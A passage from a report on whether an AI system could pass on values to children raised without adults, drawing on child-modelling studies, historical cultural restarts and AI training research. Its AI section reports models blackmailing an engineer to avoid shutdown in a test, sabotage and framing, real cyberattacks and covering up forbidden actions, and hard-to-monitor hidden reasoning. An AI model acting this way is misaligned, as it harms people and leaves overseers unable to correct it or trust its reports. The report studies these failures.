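The volunteers were not randomly assigned to install panels, so those who did may simply have been keener and worked harder. Bollinger and colleagues therefore ran three survey experiments with 1,805 people, randomly assigning them to read about an organiser with panels or one without. The effect appeared again, and it depended on what participants thought the organiser believed about solar panels. It also held for four other unusual behaviours. These experiments make the explanation more convincing, although answering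 a survey is a much smaller commitment than installing panels.

Evidence on religion bears more directly on values, but it shows only correlations. Americans who remember more examples of people acting on their faith are more likely to believe in God and more certain about it, even after allowing for how much religious teaching they had. In Ireland, people who had seen few such examples were more likely to have left Catholicism altogether. Among those who remained Catholic, people who had seen more of them agreed more closely with the Church's moral teaching. People who thought abuse by priests was common were more likely to reject Catholic doctrine, but no more likely to reject belief in God. Visible hypocrisy seems to have damaged trust in the Church more than belief in God. All of this relies on people's memories, and believers may remember their parents' sacrifices more readily than nonbelievers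 do.

### Preaching and practising

Starting in the 1960s, psychologists separated the effects of adults' words and deeds on children by having adults preach one thing and do another. In a typical experiment, a child watched an adult play a miniature bowling game, then played it, won gift certificates and could put some in a box for charity.

In *Preaching and Practicing Generosity* (1970), James Bryan and Nancy Walbek had adults urge either generosity or greed and then act generously or selfishly. The adults' actions affected how much children gave. Their preaching had little effect on giving, but it did affect what the children later told other children to do. An adult who preached generosity but acted selfishly could therefore teach children to do the same.

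Other experiments found that words had a stronger effect. In *Preaching and Practicing*, Rosenhan, Frederick and Burrowes (1967) varied how strict an adult was about earning rewards, both when instructing the child and in his own play. Children kept to a strict standard best when the adult both taught and followed it. Teaching and example both had strong effects, but teaching had the stronger one. Children tended to break the rules most when the adult was strict with them and lenient with himself.

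Eisenberg and Geisheker compared kinds of preaching in *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher*. In their first two studies, 278 children heard an adult talk about sharing. Appeals to how the recipients would feel made children more generous, whether or not the adult had power over them. In another experiment, with 108 children, neither what an adult said nor what the adult did made a significant difference.

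Practice by the children themselves may matter more than either. In Rosenhan and White's *Observation and Rehearsal as Determinants of Prosocial Behavior* (1966), the only children who gave when alone had seen an adult donate, and most of them had already given in the adult's presence. *The Elicitation and Durability of Altruistic Behavior in Children* (White, 1967) found that merely watching an adult did not significantly increase giving when the stakes were reasonably high. This agrees with Oakeshott in one respect, since the children had to practice giving as well as see it. But these were single sessions with a stranger and a small prize, which are very different from an upbringing.

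In *Raising Charitable Children*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used national surveys that followed American children and their siblings over several years, which let them account for some differences between children and between families. Under the assumptions they considered most reasonable, talking to children about giving raised the chance that they gave to charity by at least 13 percentage points. They found no evidence that parents' own giving had an effect, except among girls who were not African American.

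One possible reason is that children rarely see a parent's donation, since a bank transfer or a cheque in the post shows them little. The talk also took place in a country where, by the same researchers' figures, 65 to 69 per cent of people gave to charity. Their result is good evidence that words can move a child towards something most people already do, but it is little guide to what words could do in a settlement where nobody has done it yet.

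A parent's example may also do more harm than good. *The Development of Social Comparisons and Sharing Behavior Across 12 Countries* (Samek, Cowell and colleagues) describes a 2016 experiment in which children aged three to eight watched a parent give. Stingy parents reduced children's giving in both India and the United States, but generous parents increased it only in India. McGill University's *Experts* (2026) reports that researchers told 127 children aged 5 to 12 stories about parents whose words and actions sometimes conflicted. When words and actions conflicted, the children relied more on the parent's actions to predict how another child would act, and thought worse of the parent. The children were judging characters in stories, though, and children often judge more fairly than they share.

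### Machines as examples

The settlement's main teacher would be a machine, and people may not treat its words and actions as they treat a parent's. Children seem ready to follow robots, though. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues (2018) asked people which of several lines matched another in length, after three small robots all gave the same wrong answer. Children aged seven to nine got 87 per cent right when alone and 75 per cent with the robots, and about three-quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots'. Adults followed other people but not the robots.

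Jochen Peter and colleagues (2021) tested generosity in *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?* They had 61 children aged 8 to 10 play a game alongside a robot and decide after each round whether to give away stickers. Children gave more when the robot gave generously than when it gave little. They also expected other children to give more, which is one of the two expectations in Bicchieri's definition of a norm. A machine's example might therefore help to start a norm as well as encourage individual children.

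Adults who resist influence from robots can still be swayed by written advice. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then asked them whether the sacrifice was right. Participants' judgements moved towards the advice even when they knew a chatbot had written it, and most said they would have reached the same view without it.

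Conversation can have longer-lasting effects. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with language models. The models changed people's opinions, and more than a third of the change remained a month later. They were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

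People also pick up habits from these systems without anyone arguing for them. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that speakers in recorded talks and podcasts began to use words that ChatGPT uses disproportionately, such as "delve", more often after its release. This is evidence of imitation, though adopting a value may demand far more of a person than adopting a word.

A machine would have difficulty showing its convictions through sacrifice. A machine that doesn't eat gives up nothing by sharing food, so the children would learn little about its convictions from watching it hand out bread. It could give up something it needs, for example by going without power to keep the greenhouse warm. But an action shows belief only if someone without the belief would be unlikely to do it, and older children would know that engineers had built the machine to behave well. Its sacrifice might persuade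 them that the engineers had valued generosity, rather than that the machine did.

Other children could provide examples that the machine cannot. When an older girl gives up part of her supper, the younger children see her go hungry and know that nobody designed her to share.

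## Has a culture ever been restarted from one person, book or machine?

No community of children has grown up with a machine as its main teacher. The nearest evidence is six cases in which people or birds built a shared way of doing something from very little, such as one sailor and a Bible, a navigator from another island, or a small aircraft. Only the Pitcairn Island case involves a whole moral life. The others concern navigation, language, song and migration, but they make it easier to tell what the source supplied from what came from elsewhere.

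### Pitcairn Island

In January 1790, nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* landed on Pitcairn, a small uninhabited island in the South Pacific, to hide from the Royal Navy. Twelve Polynesian women, six Polynesian men and a baby girl were with them. *Repositioning Pitcairn's Tapa* (Albert and Purifoy, 2023) reports that by 1800 fighting, drunkenness and one case of asthma had killed every man except a sailor named John Adams. The women gave birth to 23 children in the same ten years.

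All fifteen men had grown up among people with rules about killing, land and marriage, but History Matters' *Come Ye Blessed* describes them fighting over land and the women. By 1800 only one of the men was still alive, along with ten women and a growing number of young children.

The outside world learned of the community in 1808, when an American captain, Mayhew Folger, stopped at the island. He and the naval officers who came later found the islanders peaceful, devout and generous to strangers. Frederick Beechey, who visited in 1825, heard the same sermon read three times at one service, in case anyone had missed part of it.

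Sir Charles Lucas, who edited the island's register, gave Adams the credit. In a passage reproduced by the Pitcairn Islands Study Center, he wrote that Adams had "no human guide or counselor" and only a Bible and a Prayer Book to help him raise the children. If Lucas was right, Pitcairn closely resembles the settlement in having one teacher, one body of text and a generation that knew nothing else.

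But the children had ten other adults to learn from. The women grew crops, fished and made tapa, a cloth beaten from bark, and early visitors saw girls making it too. *Bounty* descendants kept up the craft, with a break, until the 1940s, according to *The forgotten women of the 'Bounty' and their material heritage*, and women on Pitcairn and Norfolk Island are now reviving it. Making cloth is a skill rather than a value, but a woman who spent days teaching a girl to beat bark almost certainly also taught her something about how to behave.

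Visitors heard little of this because Adams did the talking. History Matters' *A Bounty of Forgotten Stories* describes him leading them away from the women and suggesting that the women spoke no English. The early reports are therefore good evidence that the community was peaceful, but not of who made it so. Lucas also overlooked Edward Young, an educated mutineer who had taught Adams to read from the ship's Bible.

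Peace may also have come for a simpler reason. The men who had fought one another were dead, and the oldest boys were about ten. This cannot be the whole explanation, because order lasted while those boys grew up, married and had children.

The Pitcairn Supreme Court's *R v Christian (No 2)* (2005) describes a period of "orderly civilisation" that ended with Adams's death in 1829. Three British seamen who had settled on the island by then took over as its leaders. One of them, George Nobbs, wrote its first laws, which covered only murder, theft, fornication and moving a boundary mark. In 1831 the navy moved everyone to Tahiti, as Adams had once asked. About eleven people died of disease there, and the rest went home within six months, reportedly appalled by Tahitian sexual behaviour. This suggests that they kept what they had learned on Pitcairn when they met people who lived differently,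 although disease was another reason to leave.

The islanders were less able to protect themselves from a bad leader. An Englishman named Joshua Hill arrived, claimed to be governor, flogged two of the earlier newcomers and exiled Nobbs. He stayed in power until the navy removed him. In 1838 a naval captain gave the island a constitution with a magistrate elected every year, partly to prevent another dictator. People who had grown up trusting one man's judgement may have found it hard to resist the next man who claimed authority. The settlement this report considers could face the same danger after handover.

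In 2004, judges sitting on Pitcairn found six men guilty of sexual offences against girls, committed between 1964 and 1999. The six made up about a third of the island's adult men, according to *Christian and Ors v The Queen* (2006), in which the Privy Council rejected their appeals. Lord Hope, one of the Privy Council judges, called the case "child abuse on a grand scale" (quoted in the NZ Herald). He thought the proven offences were almost certainly only a small part of what had happened.

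The men argued that nobody had published the relevant English laws on the island, but the courts found that islanders knew such acts were crimes. Lord Hope thought it scarcely credible that the rest of the community had been unaware of the abuse, but nobody there did anything about it until British police investigated in the 1990s.

These offences can't fairly count against Adams's teaching, because the earliest came 135 years after his death. By then the whole population had moved to Norfolk Island, a few families had returned, and missionaries had converted them to a different church. The case is more useful for showing that people can know a rule without living by it. In Bicchieri's terms, people knew the rule, but too few of them expected anyone to enforce it. The island had 90 inhabitants in 1964, so a girl who complained would have been accusing a relative or neighbour, and the magistrate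 was a neighbour too. Lord Hope also blamed the British authorities for supervising the island poorly. Police from outside eventually came to Pitcairn, but three hundred settlers on their own would have nobody outside to turn to.

### A navigator from Satawal

Hawaii's first settlers arrived from elsewhere in Polynesia roughly a thousand years ago in large double-hulled canoes. By the twentieth century, no Hawaiian knew how to find a distant island without instruments. Some scholars doubted that anyone had ever known how, and supposed canoes had drifted to Hawaii by accident. In 1973 a group in Honolulu founded the Polynesian Voyaging Society to test this theory by sailing a traditional canoe to Tahiti.

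They could design the canoe, named *Hōkūleʻa*, from drawings and written accounts, but no document could teach them to navigate it. So they turned to Mau Piailug, from the tiny island of Satawal in Micronesia, thousands of kilometres to the west. His grandfather had begun training him when he was a small child. In 1976 he used stars, swells and birds to guide *Hōkūleʻa* about 4,000 kilometres to Tahiti in a month, through waters where he had never sailed.

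Piailug's main Hawaiian student, Nainoa Thompson, already knew how to handle a canoe and had studied the night sky at a planetarium in Honolulu. Thompson worked out his own star compass, with Hawaiian names, and combined it with what Piailug taught him about reading the sea. In 1980 he navigated to Tahiti and back.

The skill of finding islands therefore returned, but as a mix of Micronesian and modern practice rather than in its old Hawaiian form. The chants, training and methods of the earlier Hawaiian navigators are mostly unknown, so nobody can tell how closely the new practice resembles theirs.

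The voyages also required the crew to agree on how to behave, and this came more slowly. The crew quarrelled so badly on the way to Tahiti in 1976 that Piailug flew home instead of guiding them back. He returned to teach Thompson only after a second attempt in 1978, when *Hōkūleʻa* capsized and a crew member, Eddie Aikau, died after paddling away on a surfboard to find help. In 2007 Piailug initiated Thompson and four other Hawaiians as master navigators in a ceremony that also gave them duties to their communities. He could pass on the authority to perform rites as well as the technique. Rivers had suspected that Pacific islanders sometimes gave up canoes because nobody was left with that authority.

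The practice has continued since Piailug died in 2010. *Hōkūleʻa* sailed around the world between 2014 and 2017, and his students have trained navigators who never studied with him. As with the Inughuit kayak, the missing knowledge came from a society that had never lost it. One man brought it to Hawaii, but generations of navigators on Satawal had kept it accurate.

### Hebrew

Children had stopped learning Hebrew at home by about the third or fourth century, so the people who revived it as a spoken language had no native speakers to learn from and worked largely from texts. In 1881 Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, a journalist from the Russian Empire, moved to Jerusalem and decided to speak only Hebrew with his family. He tried to keep his first son, born in 1882, from hearing any other language. The boy reportedly did not speak until he was four, though much of what is known about the household comes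 from the family, who had reason to embellish the story.

That household is the part of Hebrew's history that most resembles the settlement, because the boy learned Hebrew from parents who had learned it from books. But one family could not have made Hebrew a common language. From the late 1880s, schools in Jewish farming colonies began to teach every subject in Hebrew, and pupils used it with one another. Adults had a reason to speak it too, because immigrants from Russia, Romania and Yemen had no other language in common. By the end of the First World War, about 40 per cent of Jews in Palestine gave Hebrew as their main language, and millions of people speak it today.

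The learners also started with much more than a dictionary. The historian Cecil Roth remarked that Jews could speak Hebrew before Ben-Yehuda and did speak it after him. Many Jewish men had studied Hebrew texts since early childhood and prayed in Hebrew every day. Writers published newspapers and novels in Hebrew, and traders from different Jewish communities in Jerusalem sometimes bargained in it.

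Linguists disagree about how much of the old language came back. Paul Wexler argued in 1990 that modern Hebrew is really a Slavic language with Hebrew words, a view that few others accept. Ghil'ad Zuckermann calls it a hybrid of Hebrew and Yiddish, with contributions from other languages its revivers spoke. The common greeting *ma nishma*, literally "what is heard?", follows a Yiddish expression word for word, and most speakers pronounce *r* more like Yiddish or German than ancient Hebrew. Zuckermann's critics reply that the basic vocabulary and the system of verb forms are still Semitic, that all languages borrow, and that Israeli schoolchildren can read much of the Bible.

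The two sides disagree partly about what to call the result. Both accept that the texts supplied most of the words and word forms, and that the speakers' first languages supplied much of the sound and phrasing. Zuckermann's rule is that a feature was more likely to survive if more of the contributing languages had it, which matches Enquist's result for traits with several cultural parents.

Some moral and religious words returned with altered meanings. In the Bible, a *korban* is an offering brought to God, but in modern Hebrew the word usually means a victim, for example of a crime or a road accident. With no temple to bring offerings to, people used the word for something they did need to talk about. A source system could teach the settlement's children a word such as "mercy" with thousands of examples, but their grandchildren would fit the word to their own lives in the same way.

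### A sign language in Managua

The deaf children in Nicaragua who invented a sign language had even less to work from than the revivers of Hebrew. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans rarely met one another and communicated with their families through gestures that each household improvised, known as home signs. In 1977, a school in the capital, Managua, brought together about 50 deaf pupils, and by 1983 two schools had more than 400. The teachers tried to teach them to lip-read and speak Spanish, mostly without success. On the playground and the bus, the pupils pooled their gestures and began to build a common language.

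Younger children then made Nicaraguan Sign Language more systematic than the version they had learned. Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek (2004) asked signers of different ages to describe a cartoon cat rolling down a steep street. Older signers often showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, as hearing Nicaraguans do when they gesture while talking. Signers who had joined the signing community later, as young children, tended to make one sign for rolling and another for going down. Separate signs are more useful because people can recombine them to describe other events.

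Deaf people who never joined the signing community did not develop a full language on their own, even after decades of gesturing with hearing relatives. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) found that Nicaraguan home signers who had jobs and handled money could not reliably represent exact numbers above three. The ability to create language seems to be part of human biology, but people needed one another to use it.

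In a related study closer to moral understanding, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) tested whether signers could predict what a person with a mistaken belief would do. Older signers, whose version of the language had few signs for thinking and knowing, did worse than younger signers. Two years later, the older signers had learned more of these signs and did better. The study involved few people. Telling a lie from an honest error requires understanding mistaken beliefs. If that understanding depends partly on having words for thoughts, a community's language could affect which moral distinctions its members can easily make.

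Who deserves the credit for the language is still debatable. Laura Polich, who wrote a history of Nicaragua's deaf community, gives more credit to teenagers and young adults who kept meeting after they left school. Hearing adults ran the schools, and their society had laws, families and markets throughout. The language has now lasted almost 50 years, and new children still learn it from older signers.

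### A colony that began with one bird

*De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch* (Fehér, Wang and colleagues, 2009) reports a laboratory test of whether birds could recover normal song from a defective starting point. Young male zebra finches normally learn to sing by imitating adult males. The researchers raised some males with their mothers, who do not sing, and then kept them alone until they were adults. These isolates sang with an irregular rhythm, stuttered some notes and held others far too long.

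Thirteen young male birds then each grew up with a single tutor, a male raised in isolation. The pupils copied their tutors' syllables and typically invented none, but they altered what they copied. They reproduced syllables of up to 230 milliseconds accurately and shortened longer ones, in one case from 367 milliseconds to 243. If a tutor repeated one syllable too often, his pupils used it less. Ten of the thirteen pupils sang more like normal birds than their tutors did on all three measures used.

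Some of these pupils then tutored unrelated young birds, and the chain continued for up to five generations. Song became more normal over three or four generations. On two measures concerning the sound within syllables and how long it stayed the same, later pupils' songs were on average about three-quarters of the way from isolate to normal song, but they were less than halfway there on rhythm.

Fehér and colleagues describe the change with an equation:

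P(n+1) = G + cP(n) + E

P(n) is a measure of song in generation n, G is the pupil's inherited tendency, c is the weight of the tutor's song, and E is everything else in the pupil's surroundings. If c were 1, copying errors would add up and song would drift without limit. When c is below 1, each generation's song is only c times as far as the previous generation's from the form that biology and surroundings favour. The researchers estimated c at 0.86, which would halve the distance in four to five generations. The average song approached that form faster than this, so the estimate is rough.

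They also started a colony from one isolate male and three females. His was the only song in the colony at first, but his descendants could also copy their brothers and the females' calls. Within a few generations their songs approached the normal range too, and the rhythm recovered further than it had in the pairs.

In the colony, therefore, one cultural parent founded a lasting tradition, which seems to conflict with Enquist's model. Unlike in the model, though, the pupils' errors tended to correct the song, which is what Claidière and colleagues mean by an attractor. This correction worked only for features that zebra finches are disposed to produce. The pupils did not recover the particular song of the founder's father, or of any other bird the founder had never heard. Children might likewise improve on a clumsy lesson about gratitude, but they would not recover a specific institution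 such as trial by jury.

### Cranes that followed an aircraft

Only one of the six cases, the whooping crane, relied on a machine for much of the teaching. This large North American bird nearly died out in the twentieth century, and biologists wanted a second migrating flock in case something happened to the main one. Young cranes learn their route by following older birds, but the new flock had none. From 2001, pilots from Operation Migration, a Canadian non-profit, used ultralight aircraft to lead captive-bred young from Wisconsin to Florida. The pilots and handlers wore white costumes so that the birds would not get used to people.

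The cranes did learn to migrate, and a single trip behind an aircraft was enough to start a tradition that the birds went on improving. Iron Mountain Daily News' *Operation Migration to dissolve* (2018) reports that 186 birds followed the aircraft over fifteen years. The survivors of the first flight returned to Wisconsin the next spring without a guide. Older birds then taught younger ones. Thomas Mueller and colleagues (2013) tracked the flock's later migrations and found that groups with an experienced crane strayed less from a direct route than groups of young birds alone, regardless of group size.

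The cranes were much worse at raising young. In WPR's *Whooping crane conservationists consider new plans after ending aircraft assisted migrations*, Pete Fasbender of the US Fish and Wildlife Service says the flock had about 100 cranes, which could breed and lay eggs but were "poor incubators". AVweb's *Whooping Crane Migration Project Ends* reports only ten chicks. It also says about 250 birds followed the aircraft, so the published figures do not agree. By then, the effort had cost more than $20 million, according to the Star-Telegram.

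The Fish and Wildlife Service ended the flights after the autumn of 2015 because it considered the method "too artificial". It wanted adult cranes to lead the young instead, as WPR's *Whooping Crane Group To Take Up USFWS Proposals, Including Phase-Out Of Aircraft* reported. Operation Migration disagreed, and its head, Joe Duff, said in WPR's *Whooping crane group petitions continue using ultralight aircraft* that its birds had reproduced at higher rates than those from any other release method tried. The group dissolved in 2018.

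There is only weak evidence that teaching the cranes to migrate caused their breeding problem, although Michigan Public (2016) reported that it seemed to. Duff says that captive-bred birds released in other ways did no better. If that is right, the aircraft probably wasn't the cause. The cause could have been growing up without crane parents, some other effect of captivity, or the place where the birds nested. Biting black flies drove many cranes off their eggs at the main nesting site. When biologists suppressed the flies, more eggs hatched, but few chicks survived.

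If the birds did lack something that parents teach, nobody had known it needed teaching, and the failure appeared only years later, when the birds had eggs of their own. The settlement could have a similar problem. Its children would know how a machine looks after a baby but would never have seen a tired adult do it. Designers could reduce this risk by staggering the embryos' births over many years, so that older children helped raise younger ones.

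### How the cases compare

| Case | Source | What learners already had | What returned | What did not return | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitcairn | John Adams and a Bible | Ten Polynesian women who raised and taught them | A peaceful, devout community | Any reliable way to restrain powerful men | About 30 years under Adams, then under outside influence |
| Hawaiian navigation | Mau Piailug | Sailing skill, astronomy, written accounts | Finding islands without instruments | The old Hawaiian methods and training | Since 1976 |
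| Hebrew | Mainly texts | Years of reading and prayer in Hebrew, and other first languages | Everyday speech, with most of the old word forms | Ancient pronunciation and some meanings | Since the 1880s |
| Nicaraguan Sign Language | Home signs | A human capacity for language, and hundreds of other pupils | Nothing, because the language was new | Not applicable | Since the late 1970s |
| Zebra finches | One isolate's song | Inherited preferences for certain sounds | Song close to normal | Normal rhythm, in part | Up to five generations in the experiment |
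| Whooping cranes | Aircraft and costumed handlers | An inherited urge to migrate | The route between Wisconsin and Florida | Successful rearing of young | The birds still migrated when the flights ended after 15 years |

### Where the rest came from

In every case, something besides the source supplied much of what returned. For the finches it was mostly biology, and in Managua it was biology and other children. On Pitcairn it was ten women. Hawaii relied on a neighbouring society that had kept its navigators, and the revival of Hebrew drew on the languages its new speakers already knew. In none of the six cases did a source create a culture among learners who brought nothing to it.

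The choice of source still mattered. The finches learned their syllables from their tutor, and a different isolate would have given them different ones. Cranes have an urge to fly somewhere in autumn, but they aren't born knowing the route from Wisconsin to Florida. In general, the source determined the details, while the learners' biology and the others around them determined the broad form.

If values divide in the same way, the source system would matter most for values that many human societies have lacked, such as equal treatment for strangers or a right to appeal against a judge. These would also be the hardest to keep after handover, because the children would have no natural inclination to restore them if people began to abandon them.

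These six cases probably make restarts look easier than they are. People write about revivals that succeed, and most attempts to bring back a language have produced far fewer everyday speakers than Hebrew has. Mistakes in navigation or language also show quickly, whereas moral wrongs can go unpunished for decades, as men's abuse of girls on Pitcairn did.

Pitcairn still comes closest to a society that took its values from one source. It had one acknowledged teacher and one main text, and its children knew no other society. But Adams had grown up in England among people who practised the religion he taught, so he drew on memories of its practice as well as on the text. Each child also had up to eleven adults to learn from, which in Enquist's model is more than enough to keep a custom going even if it is copied with quite low fidelity. For a closer test, Adams would have had to raise the children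 alone, and with 23 born in ten years, he probably could not have kept them all alive.

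## How well can an AI system store values and hand them on?

Unlike John Adams, a source system would have no memories of people practising what it taught. It would get its values from text and training, and could pass on only what that training had left in it.

### Where a language model's values come from

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. To do this well, it must be able to imitate all kinds of characters, including judges, swindlers and science-fiction robots. Anthropic, which makes Claude, regards human-like behaviour as the default result and would not know how to train an assistant that lacked it. According to its theory, called the persona selection model, later training mostly selects and refines one of the characters the model can already imitate.

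Anthropic describes the values, ethics and character it wants for Claude in a constitution of about 20,000 words. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss its use in two kinds of training. In supervised learning, the model imitates example answers that fit the constitution. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Oakeshott thought people learn conduct first and ideals afterwards. A language model learns in a similar order, but it learns conduct from written descriptions, many of them fictional.

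A description of values can also change what a model learns from examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were meant to have before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on documents about different values could end up with different values even when the examples were identical. The examples fitted more than one rule, as they did for Wittgenstein's pupil, and the documents helped determine which rule each model learned.

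### Does the training carry over to new situations?

In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of conversations, but in the scenario the model could act on its own, for example by sending emails. Without training for such a situation, the model seems to have fallen back on its pretraining and continued the scenario as a dramatic story about an AI. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

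The researchers first trained Claude on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI did nothing wrong. In tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, it fell to about 3 per cent. The researchers then trained Claude on conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. This worked as well as the best of the earlier training with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. These results support the idea that a source system should explain why people ought to hear both sides of a quarrel, although the learner here was a model rather than a child.

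Training directly on the dilemmas also made the blackmail test a poor guide to how a model would behave elsewhere. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 that way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and the AI's reasons for what it did, and they were not specifically about blackmail. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and in related experiments the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they had probably done more than memorise it. But models still answered differently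 when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic about alignment training, which aims to give a model the values its developers intend. He writes that this training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

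The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that worked on particular tests, and they accept that Claude might still do harm in untested situations. Lindsey's judgement is about alignment training in general, and it is more relevant to the settlement because twenty years of raising children would bring many situations that no test had covered.

Before launch, engineers would want to check what the source system valued, but reading its written reasoning might not be enough. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team is therefore working on tools for examining a model's internal activity directly.

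Known faults are easier to correct. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems devise training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the systems had not used, in long conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat methods developed by 28 experienced researchers. But each fault already had a public test, so the AI systems could measure their progress. Nobody has a test for how well a machine raises children, and researchers could hardly develop one without having a machine raise some.

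### How much of a society's variety survives?

A source system with sound values could still give the children a narrow view of what people have valued. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to market prices and government statistics. All three are lossy summaries, which leave out details that nobody can recover from them. A model tends to be more accurate about what was common in its training text than about what was rare, so it would probably represent a custom of millions of people better than one that a few villages kept.

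Farrell and colleagues also argue that large models are not agents. Their point about rare cases does not depend on this claim, which is harder to defend now that models have attacked computer systems on their own.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) tested whether models can speak for people with different values. It used about 1,200 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each respondent's background and values were given to a simulated speaker. The speakers' values were placed on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as respect for religion and authority, to secular ones. The other goes from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and having a say in decisions.

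Three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Gemma 4 E4B, played these speakers in about 4,000 conversations on topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. Another model then judged which values each speaker expressed. By a strict measure, only 32 to 45 per cent of speakers expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations. When a balanced position also counted as a match, 37 to 53 per cent did, and only GPT-4o exceeded half.

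After that, the speakers changed little. By the strict measure, 2 to 7 per cent drifted from their starting position over an average of about six conversations. Stability is poor evidence that a model has the right values, because a source system could teach the same mistake for twenty years.

The share of moderate speakers fell especially sharply. About 20 per cent were supposed to be in the middle on both scales, but only 7 to 13 per cent were by the end. The share expressing both traditional and survival values grew from 10 per cent to between 18 and 39 per cent, depending on the model. Some rare combinations of values also became more common, so the models distorted the mix rather than just dropping unusual combinations.

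The speakers' backgrounds seem to have caused part of the problem. Atif and colleagues repeated the test with 82 speakers who had values but no age, religion, job or country. By the strict measure, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 44 to 71 per cent and Gemini's from 45 to 68 per cent. Perhaps the models had been replacing a person's stated values with values they associated with people of that background. The comparison is rough, however, because the smaller group had a different mix of values.

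The test used assigned roles, and a model may be much better at keeping to its own trained character. But a teacher also has to present views it does not share. If the source system told the children how people on Earth disagreed about religion or the duties of families, it might give them a distorted picture of both sides.

Carrying several models might not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers fell into two groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Atif and colleagues found that GPT-4o's speakers resembled one another in conversational style more than people did in a collection of human discussions, but varied more in what they said. Farrell and colleagues suggest building models with deliberately different perspectives and letting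 them debate. For the spacecraft, that would mean training a second system differently instead of packing another copy of the first.

Machines can also produce ideas that people have not had. Brinkmann and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games. It rediscovered human strategies and went beyond them. After an earlier version beat the world champion Lee Sedol in 2016, human players improved and began to find moves that neither people nor the program had played. But Go has a winner, so the program could test its new strategies by playing. A system that invented new ideas of fairness would have no such test.

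### What a lineage of models loses

Engineers can copy a model's weights exactly, so a source system could move to new hardware without losing anything. But if it stayed unchanged, it wouldn't learn about the settlement's people or its past quarrels. To keep it up to date, someone might train each new version partly on text written by the one before, creating a series called a model lineage. Developers already pass on values in a similar way. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude wrote the advice used to train Claude models.

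In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) measured how much vocabulary is lost when each model learns from the previous model's writing. The first model, a simple one that predicts each word mainly from the two before it, learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. It then wrote a text of the same length, from which a second model learned, and so on for twelve generations. By the end, the training text contained only 20 per cent as many different rare words (those outside Darwin's 1,000 most common) as at the start. The last model wrote phrases such as "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids".

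When 30 per cent of each generation's text came fresh from Darwin's book, the decline levelled off, and the final figure was 75 per cent. Even with 10 per cent fresh text, it was 49 per cent. Results for Melville's *Moby-Dick* were almost the same.

Chance explains nearly all of the loss. If a word appears once in a 30,000-word text, and a model writes a new text of that length by choosing words at the same frequencies, the word has a 37 per cent chance of being left out. Once it is gone, later models cannot learn it from the copies. A calculation based only on chance matched Le's results to within three percentage points at every generation.

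The loss is closer to drift than to the process Henrich described, which Le cites as the cause. Rare words were more likely to vanish, and how hard a word was to copy made no difference.

If values behave like words, a lineage would keep the rule against stealing, which comes up constantly, but could lose duties that rarely matter, such as how to treat a surrendering enemy. An isolated settlement would have no enemies, so its people would write nothing new about them. But unlike a word, a value can be expressed in thousands of different passages, much as the surviving French tales of knights preserve the ideals of the lost ones. The largest model Le tested had 125 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. A larger model trained on far more text should lose a widely discussed value much more slowly.

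Selecting the best text for the next model can make the loss worse. Le tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model already trained on ordinary text, keeping only half of the previous model's output in each generation. After ten generations, the number of different rare words fell to 5 per cent of the original when Le kept the half that the model rated most probable, and to 57 per cent when the half was chosen at random. Engineers who kept only the most typical moral advice might lose the unusual cases in the same way. Favouring rare words in the simpler model saved more of them, but also more of the model's mistakes.

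### An equation for a lineage

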